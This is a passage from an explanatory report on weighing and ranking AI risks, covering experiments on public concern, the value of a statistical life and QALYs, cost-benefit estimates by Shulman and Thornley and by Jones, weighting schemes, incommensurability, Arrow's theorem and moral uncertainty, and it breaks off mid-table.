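| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
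| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would normally pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

Six of the seven changes for immediate risks are increases, though only one is clearly more than noise. The critics' best evidence is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise. Its P-value implies a 95% range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction effect but not a large one. Participants in Study 3 also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines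 they had read.

The experiments measure public concern, though, not funding or law. A participant can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, but a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than the article's title.

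Evidence about research is limited. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics in conference proceedings from 2020 to 2025, so safety hadn't crowded ethics out of these venues. But their sample includes two conferences devoted to ethics and omits preprints, which safety researchers often use, and the counts can't establish what people would have studied otherwise. Open hostility between the fields is also rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 32 of the papers they examined as attempts to discredit the other field, though such attempts were more common among ethics papers than safety papers.

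A proper test of displacement would track grants and legislative time. The EU's postponement is weak evidence of displacement, because the Commission attributed it to late standards and the same amendment banned a present harm. SB 53 is harder for the defenders to explain, because it is a law about AI risk that doesn't count discrimination as one. But we don't know whether legislators would otherwise have written a law about discrimination.

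### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor and colleagues think the more neglected question is how institutions should change. They wrote their November 2026 essay to launch STABL, a non-profit research organisation. In it, they sort opinions by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously.

Many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics take only the transformation seriously. The critics want to slow capabilities down because they expect capabilities to decide everything. People at the other extreme know the obstacles well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the transformation and the obstacles seriously. For example, if clinical trials delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs, they would ask how to make testing faster without giving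 up its purpose.

Governance specialists favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to absorb a shock and recover, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so governments can't rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them.

Officials should therefore rank measures by their total effect across risks. A stockpile or an emergency team may help with many risks without being the best answer to any of them, so the UK prepares for consequences that different emergencies share. In the running example, a measure that cut the expected loss from each of the three risks by 15% would save $2.85 billion, while one that halved the expected loss from the catastrophe would save $2.5 billion. An official who considered the risks one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, could easily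 miss the broader measure.

Alignment researchers can object that society can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues don't propose dropping alignment, but someone must still decide how to divide the portfolio, and their essay gives no figures for that or for how neglected resilience is. They also cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance that holds back progress, but critics in AI ethics can object that a tenant who loses a home after bad advice might prefer the ban. Accumulative harms are also a problem for Kapoor and colleagues, since the institutions they want to reform may be losing their reasons to serve people.

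The approach works best where people who fear different things want the same measure. The UK government said in October 2026 that it would look at how to report near misses involving AI, in which something went wrong but caused no harm. An official who fears a rogue AI and one who fears a hospital outage could both use those reports without first agreeing on which danger is worse.

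## Putting different harms into one unit

To choose the measure with the largest total effect, officials need a way to add up the harms each one prevents, which may be deaths in one case and fraud or wrongly refused benefits in another. The three main methods are to give each death a money value, to count years of healthy life, and to score every harm on several criteria and add the weighted scores. All three depend on judgements that can change how the harms rank.

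### Pricing a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount a government will count as the benefit of preventing one death on average. It comes from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one of them would be saved. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was exactly that, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

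Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or look at what they do pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. They can also measure the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. Both methods can be biased, because workers in dangerous jobs may not know the risk or may have no better offer, and survey respondents don't have to pay the amount they state.

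These prices come from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and experts dispute whether they hold for very different ones. The judge Richard Posner used a lower value of life for very remote risks, since people don't pay for safety in proportion to the probability. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, objects that a life is worth the same whatever the risk of losing it. It values each of the 6.8 billion people alive in 2009 at $5 million, or $34 quadrillion in total, so even a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the planet would count as an expected loss of $34 billion.

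Large risks cause the opposite problem because people can't pay in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death can't pay $5.9 million to avoid a 50% chance of it.

### Lives or years of life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) usually gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 25. The main alternative is to count the years lost. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), common in global health, works the same way but counts healthy years lost.

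Whether harm is measured in lives or in years of life can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose faulty medical advice from chatbots kills 1,000 patients who each had five years left, and faulty driving software kills 200 people who each had 40. At $11.8 million per life, the medical errors cost $11.8 billion and the crashes $2.4 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, the medical errors cost $500 million and the crashes $800 million.

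Covid raised the same problem. *Containment efficiency and control strategies for the Corona pandemic costs* (2020) puts the remaining life expectancy of those who died at about 11 years and cites values of $100,000 to $300,000 per year of life. At those values, a death counts as $1.1 million to $3.3 million, far below the usual value of a statistical life (VSL).

Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) can include AI harms that kill nobody, which is an advantage when comparing risks. If dependence on chatbots made a million people each lose 5% of a healthy year, the total loss would be 50,000 QALYs, as much as 1,250 deaths of people with 40 healthy years left. But such percentages come from surveys about how bad people think a condition is, and if the right figure were 1%, the total would equal only 250 such deaths. The method also gives less weight to saving someone with a chronic illness than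 to saving a healthy person, which many people consider unjust.

### What a small cut in the risk of mass death is worth

Shulman and Thornley use the VSL to ask what the US government should pay to prevent a global catastrophe, which they define as at least 5 billion deaths. They consider a package of measures that would lower the chance of one over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points:

1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9.
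2. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

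The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test even if only people now living in the United States count. The calculation also stays close to the kind of risks where people's choices show what they would pay to reduce them, since 0.055 percentage points over a decade is only about 1 in 20,000 per year.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's published estimates, which imply about a 1.85% chance of global catastrophe per decade from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. They then suggest imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is 0.5 percentage points.

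This guess matters more than the price of a life. Here is the value of the package to Americans now alive, in billions of dollars, for different prices and different cuts in the risk:

| Price and discount rate | Cut of 0.01 points | Cut of 0.1 points | Cut of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 per life-year, 7% | 16 | 165 | 824 |
| $100,000 per life-year, 7% | 33 | 330 | 1,648 |
| $7 million per life, 7% | 52 | 517 | 2,584 |
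| $11.8 million per life, 3% | 129 | 1,288 | 6,439 |
| $16.5 million per life, 3% | 180 | 1,801 | 9,004 |

The $400 billion package is worth buying if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, whichever of the listed prices is put on a life, and not worth buying if it cuts the risk by only 0.01 points. The price of a life changes the answer only in the middle column. Shulman and Thornley reject the lowest price, a common threshold for medical treatments, because it has not kept up with inflation since the mid-1990s.

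Most of the money would go toward vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. If cutting the chance of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion, the AI spending would pay for itself by cutting that chance by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. This figure is more useful for ranking AI against other risks than the result for the whole package, because a package can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts fail.

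### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones instead considers only AI's existential risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with a comparison to Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

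In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. The risk is 1% if they spend nothing on safety. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. A person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations have no weight. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, compared with about 0.14% for Shulman and Thornley's package.

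Jones also tried 10 million combinations of assumptions. On average, they justified spending 8.1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, and 65% of them justified spending at least 1%. A third justified no spending, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Jones repeated the conclusion about 1% in the book chapter version of the paper.

These shares look too high given the inputs in the March 2025 version. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to weigh the benefit against one year of lost consumption instead of ten. The last column below keeps Jones's formula and inputs but counts the cost of all ten years. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's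 worth of safety.

| Assumption changed | Jones's answer, share of GDP a year | Safety bought by the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
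| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the basic case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk passes about 2.4%. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify the original 15.8%. The 5% and 10% risks match the medians in the AI Impacts survey, which Jones cites, but respondents were not estimating risk over the next ten years.

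The two papers value lives at similar rates and differ mainly over what money can buy, so this doesn't refute Shulman and Thornley. On Jones's curve, $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 800,000, far too little to pay for itself. The curve includes no cheap, effective measures at the start of spending, but Shulman and Thornley expect them because the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote. Neither paper has data on how far AI safety spending reduces the risk, and a better estimate of the VSL wouldn't help resolve the disagreement.

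### Counting future generations

Jones counts future people cautiously, adding one generation as large as today's population and valuing each of its lives at twice an average remaining life. This raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. When the full cost is counted, optimal spending rises from zero to about 4.9%, so spending anything is justified only if that generation is included.

Other authors count far more people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* does the billion-year calculation behind maxipok with a population of 10 billion instead of one billion, so the total lives lost to extinction would be ten million times the number of people killed today. Without discounting, a $10 billion programme would then be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of extinction by less than one in 500 billion.

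Shulman and Thornley think an argument of this kind "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or to keep people in sealed underground colonies in case they had to rebuild civilisation. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley also think the argument would achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because that analysis already justifies funding the best measures, and later measures have less risk left to remove. If safer laboratories and early detection would each halve a 1% risk, the first one adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

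The exception is a refuge where a few people could survive and start again. It would save hardly anyone now alive but might save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would have the government spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

This is democratic, but it makes the value of future people depend on how much present voters care about them, which is easy to change. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of participants who considered extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences.

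### Weights and ranges

Money and life-years leave out much of what makes some harms wrong, such as refusing people a hearing. An official can include it by scoring each harm on several criteria. Take two invented harms:

| Criterion | Power failure caused by AI | Faulty benefits software | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 80 | 0 to 100 |
| Financial loss | $9 billion | $1 billion | 0 to $10 billion |
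| People refused a hearing | 100,000 | 900,000 | 0 to 1 million |

Each harm gets a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, based on where it falls in the range. Suppose the official cares most about lives and weights deaths at 50%, money at 30% and hearings at 20%. The power failure scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 39. The benefits software scores 61 and ranks first.

If someone then adds a pandemic to the list, the scale for deaths has to extend to 1 million, and the scores for 20 and 80 deaths shrink to almost zero. With the same weights, the power failure now scores 29 and the benefits software 21, so their order reverses although neither harm has changed.

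The mistake was to weight "deaths" in general. A weight of 50% against 30% makes the whole range of deaths worth $16.7 billion, which is $167 million per death on the first scale and $16,700 on the second. Swing weighting avoids this by having the official judge how bad it would be to move from the bottom to the top of each scale, then set the weights in proportion.

At $10 million per life, a swing from 0 to 100 deaths is as bad as losing $1 billion. The full swing in financial loss is $10 billion, so money should get ten times the weight of deaths. Hearings have no market price, so the official has to choose one:

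| Price of a refused hearing | Weights for deaths, money and hearings | Power failure | Benefits software | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 7%, 67%, 27% | 64 | 36 | Power failure |
| $12,000 | 4%, 43%, 52% | 45 | 55 | Benefits software |

The order changes at $9,250 per person. Scoring therefore still puts a price on rights, although expressing the price as a percentage can make it harder to see.

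Agencies often choose weights much less carefully. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency weighted threat at 20% and consequences at 80% when distributing many of its security grants, and used 10% and 90% for some programmes that also covered natural disasters. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that officials seemed to have picked these weights ad hoc. Population dominated the consequences, so the formula allocated money mostly by population. Another of the department's tools multiplied experts' scores by experts' weights and gave results to three or four significant figures, though the experts had little experience of terrorist attacks to draw on.

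### Three attempts outside AI

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They ranked cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm such as damaged materials separately, and made no attempt to add the four together. Frederick Allen, a member of the group, set the results beside opinion polls in EPA Journal (1987):

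| Problem | EPA experts | Place among 15 problems in public polls |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low risk | 1st |
| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low risk | 3rd |
| Indoor air pollution | High risk to health | 10th |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High risk to health | 11th |
| Global warming | High ecological and welfare risk | 15th |

The agency's actual priorities were closer to the public's. Allen thought the public lacked some of the experts' information, but also that the two groups had answered different questions. Experts added up harm across the country, and few people live near a waste site. The public cared whether a risk was voluntary, familiar and within their control, and whether someone was to blame. People also distinguished national problems from their own. In one poll, 76% called chemical waste a most serious problem, but only 16% thought any was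 close enough to threaten their health.

More information did not close the gap quickly. In a March 1990 US poll reproduced in *Comparing perceptions of risk*, 66% called hazardous waste sites very serious, but only 22% said the same of indoor air pollution, which the EPA's science advisers still listed as a priority. Opinion on global warming may have moved more, since 48% considered it very serious by then.

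*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to make such comparisons fairer. Experts define the risks and describe each one on a summary sheet, using the same attributes for all of them. Groups of other people then discuss and rank the risks. The test case was a fictitious middle school with 22 risks to health and safety.

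*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers. Participants ranked the risks as wholes and also weighted their separate attributes, and the rankings implied by the weights were fairly consistent with the direct ones. People and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about the weights, which can happen because a risk that is worse on most attributes will rank high under almost any weights. Agreement was lower for a set of "high-variance" risks.

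This is encouraging, but the participants were professionals, and all 22 risks threatened the health or safety of the same students. A loss of democratic control and a wave of fraud are harder to rank against each other, because each is worse on different attributes. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* later tested the method on homeland security, where the risks are more varied. Its rankings were better informed than those of a national survey and showed less evidence of bias, but this doesn't establish that people with different values will agree.

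The Department of Homeland Security had hoped to go further and measure everything from terrorism to floods on one scale. The National Research Council advised against this, concluding that combining such different risks in a common metric "is not a practical goal" and would probably mislead. It recommended comparing them side by side. The department had good models of floods and earthquakes, but its terrorism models were untested, so a single total would have mixed sound figures with guesses. The council was more hopeful about using one model to compare ways of reducing risk, since the same investment might help against both a flood and a bomb.

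The department still wanted numbers, so after ranking cross-border threats as different as drug smuggling and invasive species, it converted the order into a scale that shows how many times worse one threat is than another (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016, *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*). Such a scale is useful for dividing a budget, but its distances still come from people's judgements.

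### Which orders survive other conversion rates

In the table for the US package, the value of a life ranges from about $2 million (40 years at $50,000) to $16.5 million, a factor of about eight. If one harm is more than eight times as large as another, their ranking stays the same across this range. The Delphi rubric unintentionally implies rates as low as $10,000 for AI risks.

Mass death usually passes this test. Suppose Risk B, the invented catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, killed 5 billion people. That is 500,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $1 trillion to $8.25 trillion, compared with $10 billion for routine security incidents. The catastrophe would rank below the routine incidents only if a life were valued at less than $20,000. Even at $2 million per life, it would rank higher unless its annual probability fell below one in a million. The $50 trillion loss assumed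 for Risk B in the earlier comparisons comes to only $10,000 per death, so that figure fits an economic disaster rather than one that kills most of humanity.

Extinction is anywhere from about 1% worse to millions of times worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people, depending on how much future lives count. No evidence about AI can settle how much they count.

Attitudes to risk can matter as much. Slides by Jones from November 2025 summarise his earlier model of whether to develop an AI that would bring very fast growth but might kill everyone. People with a low aversion to risk (an α of 1 in the utility function used earlier) would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while those with an α of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less. If the AI also halved death rates, even people with an α of 3 would accept about 25%.

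Whether the power failure or the benefits software ranks higher depends on the dollar value assigned to a refused hearing. An analyst can't say what that value should be, but can tell legislators that the order changes at $9,250 and ask whether they would set the value higher or lower.

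## Setting priorities without a common unit

Legislators may be unable to say whether a refused hearing is worth more or less than $9,250. They may lack evidence about what a refused hearing does to people, or they may each have a firm answer but disagree with one another. Or a legislator who knows all the facts may find that neither the power failure nor the faulty benefits software is worse, and that they aren't equally bad either.

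These problems need different remedies. Research can supply missing evidence, but it can't settle a disagreement about values. That takes bargaining, a vote or a division of the budget. If two harms can't be ranked even in principle, neither research nor argument will produce a ranking, and someone has to choose without one.

Disputes about AI often combine these problems. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics and alignment researchers disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and, separately, about values. Alignment researchers mostly aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Even if new evidence settled how likely loss of control is, the two groups could still rank the risks differently.

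### Harms that may have no order

A ranking doesn't always need a common unit. We can judge a million deaths to be worse than one stolen password without converting either into dollars. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a harder case, in which the options can't be ranked at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but to most people it doesn't seem to be. Raz called such options incommensurable. His test, quoted in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), is that neither option is better and there is or could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

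Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. For harms, it uses a small worsening instead:

1. Neither the power failure nor the benefits software is worse than the other.
2. A power failure that costs $100 million more is worse than the original one.
3. The costlier power failure is still not worse than the benefits software.
4. If the original harms were equally bad, the costlier failure would be worse than the software, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally bad.

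Some philosophers reply that the person making these judgements may not know enough. Suppose a refused hearing has a correct price somewhere between $4,000 and $12,000, but nobody knows what it is. The ranking changes at a price of $9,250, and adding $100 million to the cost of the power failure raises that threshold only to $9,375. The person would be as unsure as before, even though one harm really is worse.

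John Broome argues in the same book that these cases show only vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange and some definitely aren't, but there is no definite answer for those in between. "Worse than" could be vague in the same way. On the account of vagueness that Broome uses, a statement is definitely true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. Setting a price for a refused hearing makes "worse" precise. The power failure is worse at $4,000 and the software is worse at $12,000, so if both prices are acceptable, neither harm is definitely worse. Broome used to support his view with a general principle about comparisons. He now accepts Luke Elson's counterexamples to it but still thinks vagueness is the best explanation.

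Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". One of her examples compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks one small step along the line can't make two artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The step-by-step reasoning is the weak point. It resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does.

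Someone drawing up a ranked list can leave this dispute open, because on all these views nobody can yet rank one harm above the other. The dispute matters more when choosing between options. The economist Amartya Sen held that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. Chang also requires the options to stand in some positive relation, such as parity.

Sen's rule can permit a series of choices that together lead to a worse result. Suppose an official moves money from protecting the power grid to reviewing benefit decisions, since neither is better. A year later, the official moves it to a slightly worse grid project, since that is no worse than the reviews. The rule allows both moves, but together they replace a good grid project with a poorer one. Broome argues that choosing the reviews over the good grid project already meant rejecting the poorer one, unless the official no longer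 stands by that choice. An agency can avoid the problem by recording its reasons and reopening the decision only when something relevant has changed.

### What can still be ordered

If one risk is worse than another on every measure and time horizon that people accept, it ranks higher no matter how they weight the measures. If it is worse on some and better on others, the pair is left unranked, so the result is a partial order.

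Take the three invented risks from earlier and add Risk D, a certain loss of $3 billion a year from faulty AI advice to people with average incomes. These are the figures for one year, in billions of dollars:

| Risk | Expected loss | Average of the worst 1% | Income-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: security incidents | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: catastrophe | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| C: loss to poorer people | 4 | 4 | 16 |
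| D: faulty advice | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Comparing them two at a time gives six pairs:

| Pair | Worse by expected loss | Worse by worst 1% | Worse by income-weighted loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | Open |
| A and C | A | A | C | Open |
| B and C | B | B | C | Open |
| A and D | A | A | A | Settled: A is worse |
| B and D | B | B | B | Settled: B is worse |
| C and D | C | C | C | Settled: C is worse |

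Better evidence could settle two of the open pairs. If the catastrophe's yearly probability turned out to be above 1 in 3,125, B would be worse than both A and C on all three measures. But the order of A and C would stay open, because it depends on whether to give extra weight to poorer people's losses.

Agreeing on a horizon can also help settle the ranking. If the catastrophe's probability doubles every year and everyone accepts a four-year horizon, B's expected loss of $75 billion exceeds even C's income-weighted loss of $64 billion. B is then the worst of the four on every measure, and only the order of A and C remains unsettled. If someone insists on also considering a one-year horizon, the order of the other pairs becomes unsettled again.

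Adding a measure can never settle an open pair, but it may undo an existing ranking. With enough measures, a partial order can rank almost nothing, so people still have to argue about which measures to include. If someone persuaded the others to drop income weights, for example, that would settle two of the three open pairs, with C ranked lower in both.

### Why voting doesn't solve it

A committee could try to order the pairs of risks that remain unranked by having each professional group rank the risks and then taking a vote. Suppose security engineers rank by expected loss (A, B, C), alignment researchers by the worst 1% (B, A, C) and governance specialists by income-weighted loss (C, A, B). A majority puts A above B, A above C and B above C, so the vote gives the order A, B, C.

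Now suppose the alignment researchers decide that automated refusals weaken human control over institutions, and move C above A:

| Group | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | A | B | C |
| Alignment researchers | B | C | A |
| Governance specialists | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups rank risk A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. The majority ranking is circular, though each group's own ranking is consistent. If the committee votes on two risks and then votes between the winner and the third, the risk left out of the first vote always wins. The chair can therefore decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

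The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he wanted a method of combining rankings to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any consistent rankings that the groups submit.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every group ranks one risk above another, so does the result.
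- Non-dictatorship: no group's ranking prevails whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two risks in the result depends only on how the groups rank those two.

With at least three risks and at least two groups, no method can meet all five.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Awarding points for each place avoids cycles but fails the last condition, which matters a great deal for lists of AI risks. In the first set of rankings, giving 2, 1 and 0 points puts A ahead of B by 4 to 3. Suppose someone adds two more catastrophes to the list. The security engineers and governance specialists rank both directly below B, and the alignment researchers rank both between B and A. With points from 4 down to 0, B leads A by 9 to 8, even though no group has changed its mind about A and B. Whoever drafts the list can therefore influence the result by splitting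 a risk into several entries.

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone. Groups could also report how much worse they consider one risk than another, and Sen extended Arrow's framework to cover such information. But the committee would then have to decide how strong one group's concern must be to outweigh another's, which would require the kind of exchange rate the vote was meant to avoid. Arrow thought such comparisons between groups made no sense.

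Committees can reach decisions despite the theorem, and not every vote ends in a cycle. All three groups would put D last, for example, so any sensible method will rank it last. Voting can also be a fair way to decide, but winning a vote doesn't show that a risk is worse than the others.

### Acting while people disagree

The same difficulty can arise for one person who is unsure which moral view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) treat rival moral theories somewhat like voters. They argue that the right way to combine the theories depends on whether they give only rankings, amounts of value on separate scales, or amounts that can be compared across theories.

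For theories with separate scales, they suggest normalising. An official rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of spread, across the available options. The official then weights each theory by how likely it seems to be right and adds up the weighted scores for each option. This stops a theory that counts trillions of future lives from winning merely because its numbers are larger.

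Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that methods like this can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the person takes seriously. A small invented example shows how that can happen. An official considers two theories equally likely and faces two decisions:

| Decision | Theory | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | First | 10 | 0 | −1,000 |
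| Spring | Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | Second | 10 | 0 | −1,000 |

In spring, Z scores so low under the first theory that rescaling shrinks X's 10-point lead over Y to almost nothing. The official therefore chooses Y, which leads X by 1 point under the second theory. In autumn the theories swap roles, and the official chooses Y again. Under each theory, the two choices score a total of 1 point, but choosing X both times would have scored 10. Including Z on the list caused this loss, even though the official never chose it.

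Nick Bostrom has proposed a moral parliament, developed with Toby Ord, in which moral theories receive imaginary delegates in proportion to their probability. The delegates bargain as if each side's chance of winning a vote equalled its share of the seats, so a majority has a reason to compromise. Suppose one theory has 60% of the seats and another 40%, and each side's delegates consider the other's favourite policy worthless. Both sides would accept a compromise they rate at 70% of the value of their own favourite, because a vote would give the larger side only a 60% chance of getting its favourite and the smaller side a 40% chance. If they rated the compromise at only 50%, the larger side would refuse. The main objection is that the outcome depends on the bargaining rules and on what happens if talks fail, and the theories don't determine either.

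A funder can avoid imaginary bargaining by splitting its budget between worldviews and spending each share according to that worldview. Open Philanthropy calls this worldview diversification. It suits causes in which the first few million dollars do the most good, and it protects the funder from staking everything on one mistaken view. But someone still has to choose the shares, and a fixed split can waste money. Suppose a funder assigns $50 million to each of two worldviews. Each share could fund a project that scores 10 under its own worldview and zero under the other, or the combined $100 million could fund a project that scores 15 under both. Keeping the budgets separate would produce a worse result by both standards, unless the rules allow trades between them.

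People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law, to people working on near-term and long-term AI concerns. These agreements suit urgent matters on which people are unlikely to resolve their disagreements soon. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters never had to agree on where rights come from.

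Stix and Maas also give historical reasons to cooperate. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers argued with each other in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence over policy as a result. Three or four cases are too few to show that unity causes success, but the advice to cooperate is plausible where both sides already want the same rule. Bristow and colleagues find that AI ethics and alignment researchers support many of the same policy proposals.

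The main objection is that vague wording can hide a disagreement until someone has to spend money. Two groups may both support "outside testing" of AI models, one to check whether the models help with weapons and the other to check whether they discriminate. If each test costs $6 million and the regulator has $10 million, it can pay for only one, and the agreement doesn't help decide which. Agreements like this may therefore work only temporarily.

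There may also be few people in a position to negotiate them. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among the researchers they studied stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

### Ranking actions instead of risks

People may agree more easily on measures to reduce risks than on how to rank the risks themselves, and budgets pay for measures. *Worst Things First?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects papers from a conference on whether the US government should tackle the largest environmental risks first, as many people had concluded from the Environmental Protection Agency's 1987 comparison. Finkel's opening chapter describes a "hard version" in which experts compare the size of each risk with the cost of reducing it and look for the "biggest bang for the buck". On this argument, an agency should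 rank actions by how much harm they prevent per dollar or per hour of work.

That order can be the reverse of a ranking by size. Suppose an official has another $10 million to spend on one of the three original risks:

| Risk | Expected loss | Reduction from the next $10 million | Loss prevented | Prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: security incidents | $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | $1 |
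| B: catastrophe | $5 billion | 0.4% | $20 million | $2 |
| C: loss to poorer people | $4 billion | 2% | $80 million | $8 |

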